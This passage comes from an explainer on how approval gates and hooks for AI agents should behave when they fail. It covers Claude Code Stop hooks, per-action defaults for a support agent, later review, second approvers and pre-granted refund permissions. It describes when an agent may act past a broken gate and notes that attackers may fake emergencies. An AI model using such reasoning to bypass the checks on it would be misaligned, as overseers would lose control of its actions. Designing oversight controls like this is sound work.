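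At the same 3% denial rate, allowing a request costs $1.20 on average and blocking it costs $1,455, so a fail-closed rule written for refunds would be a bad choice here.

Claude Code has a similar exception. A `Stop` hook runs when the agent finishes its answer, and blocking at that point makes the agent keep working. If a broken hook blocked every attempt to finish, the agent could go on indefinitely, because it can't repair a hook that won't run. Claude Code therefore ignores `onFailure: "block"` on these hooks.

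The Kubernetes outage had the same cause, because the blocked changes included the one that would have restarted the webhook. Any company with a fail-closed gate should check that repairing the gate and stopping the agent don't require approval through the gate.

An action that skips a broken gate for this reason should be as limited as possible. Suspending an account until somebody reviews it is safer than deleting it, because an agent can be wrong about an emergency, and an attacker may try to fake one.

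### Defaults for each action

A company doesn't have to choose one default for everything. In both Claude Code and Cursor, developers set the failure behaviour for each hook and can limit a hook to particular tools. A support agent's settings might look like this:

| Action | If the gate does not answer |
|---|---|
| Look up an order | Allow |
| Suspend an account that may be hijacked | Allow, and alert a person immediately |
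| Add $60 in store credit | Allow, and review it the next day |
| Pay a $150 refund | Block until the gate is back |
| Repeat a refund whose outcome is unknown | Block until somebody has checked with the provider |

Jiang and colleagues make a similar distinction when a script is about to repeat a call the company has already paid for. By default, their system denies the repeat if the call has an effect outside the system, and gives only a warning if the call reads something without changing it.

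### Reversible actions and later review

Allowing an action and reviewing it later works best when someone can undo the action completely. Anthropic says its auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the project without a classifier check because developers can review the edits in version control, which keeps the earlier versions.

Store credit is a weaker case because the company can take back $60 only if the customer hasn't spent it. What Deng and colleagues call refusal safety is also lost with later review, since a manager can reverse the credit but not prevent it. The company therefore has to make sure the review happens. If the list of actions to review exists only in the worker's memory, a crash during the outage could erase it.

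### A second approver

If the usual manager or gate is unavailable, the request can go to a second approver. That person needs a separate route to the worker, because a broken approval screen would block both managers if they shared it. The second approver also needs to answer the same saved request as the first, so that a late yes from the first manager can't cause another refund.

The second approver could be a classifier. Anthropic's auto mode uses the reverse order, with the classifier first and a person as the backup. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode hands the decision to the user, or ends the run if there is no user. Anthropic notes that auto mode sometimes denies a call because the classifier gave no verdict.

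A classifier that stops 89% of dangerous commands may be a better backup than allowing everything. But Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and its tests covered coding, not refunds. For a large payment, asking another manager to approve it is safer than relying on the classifier.

### Permission granted in advance

A manager can also prepare for an outage by approving some actions before it starts. Suppose that at 9:00 the manager allows one worker to pay up to ten refunds of at most $50 each until 17:00. The worker saves this permission, and the gate goes down at 10:05. The worker can still pay small refunds within those limits, but the $150 refund has to wait.

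However, the manager can't reliably withdraw the permission during the outage, as with any approval that a disconnected worker already holds. The limits keep the possible loss to $500. An earlier expiry would reduce the risk further, but if the permission lasted only an hour, customers would be left waiting for most of a long outage.

The limits must also still apply after a crash, so the worker should save each use before it sends the refund. Otherwise, a restart could reset the count to zero. If a supervisor starts a second worker with a copy of the permission, each could pay ten refunds, and the possible loss would double to $1,000. The permission should name one worker, or the manager should divide the ten refunds between the workers in advance.

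Many users already grant permission in advance, but much more broadly. Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing certain shell commands without a prompt. About 5% allowed every command, and another 43% allowed programs such as Python that can run almost anything. Auto mode ignores these very broad rules, but they apply again when the user switches to another mode.
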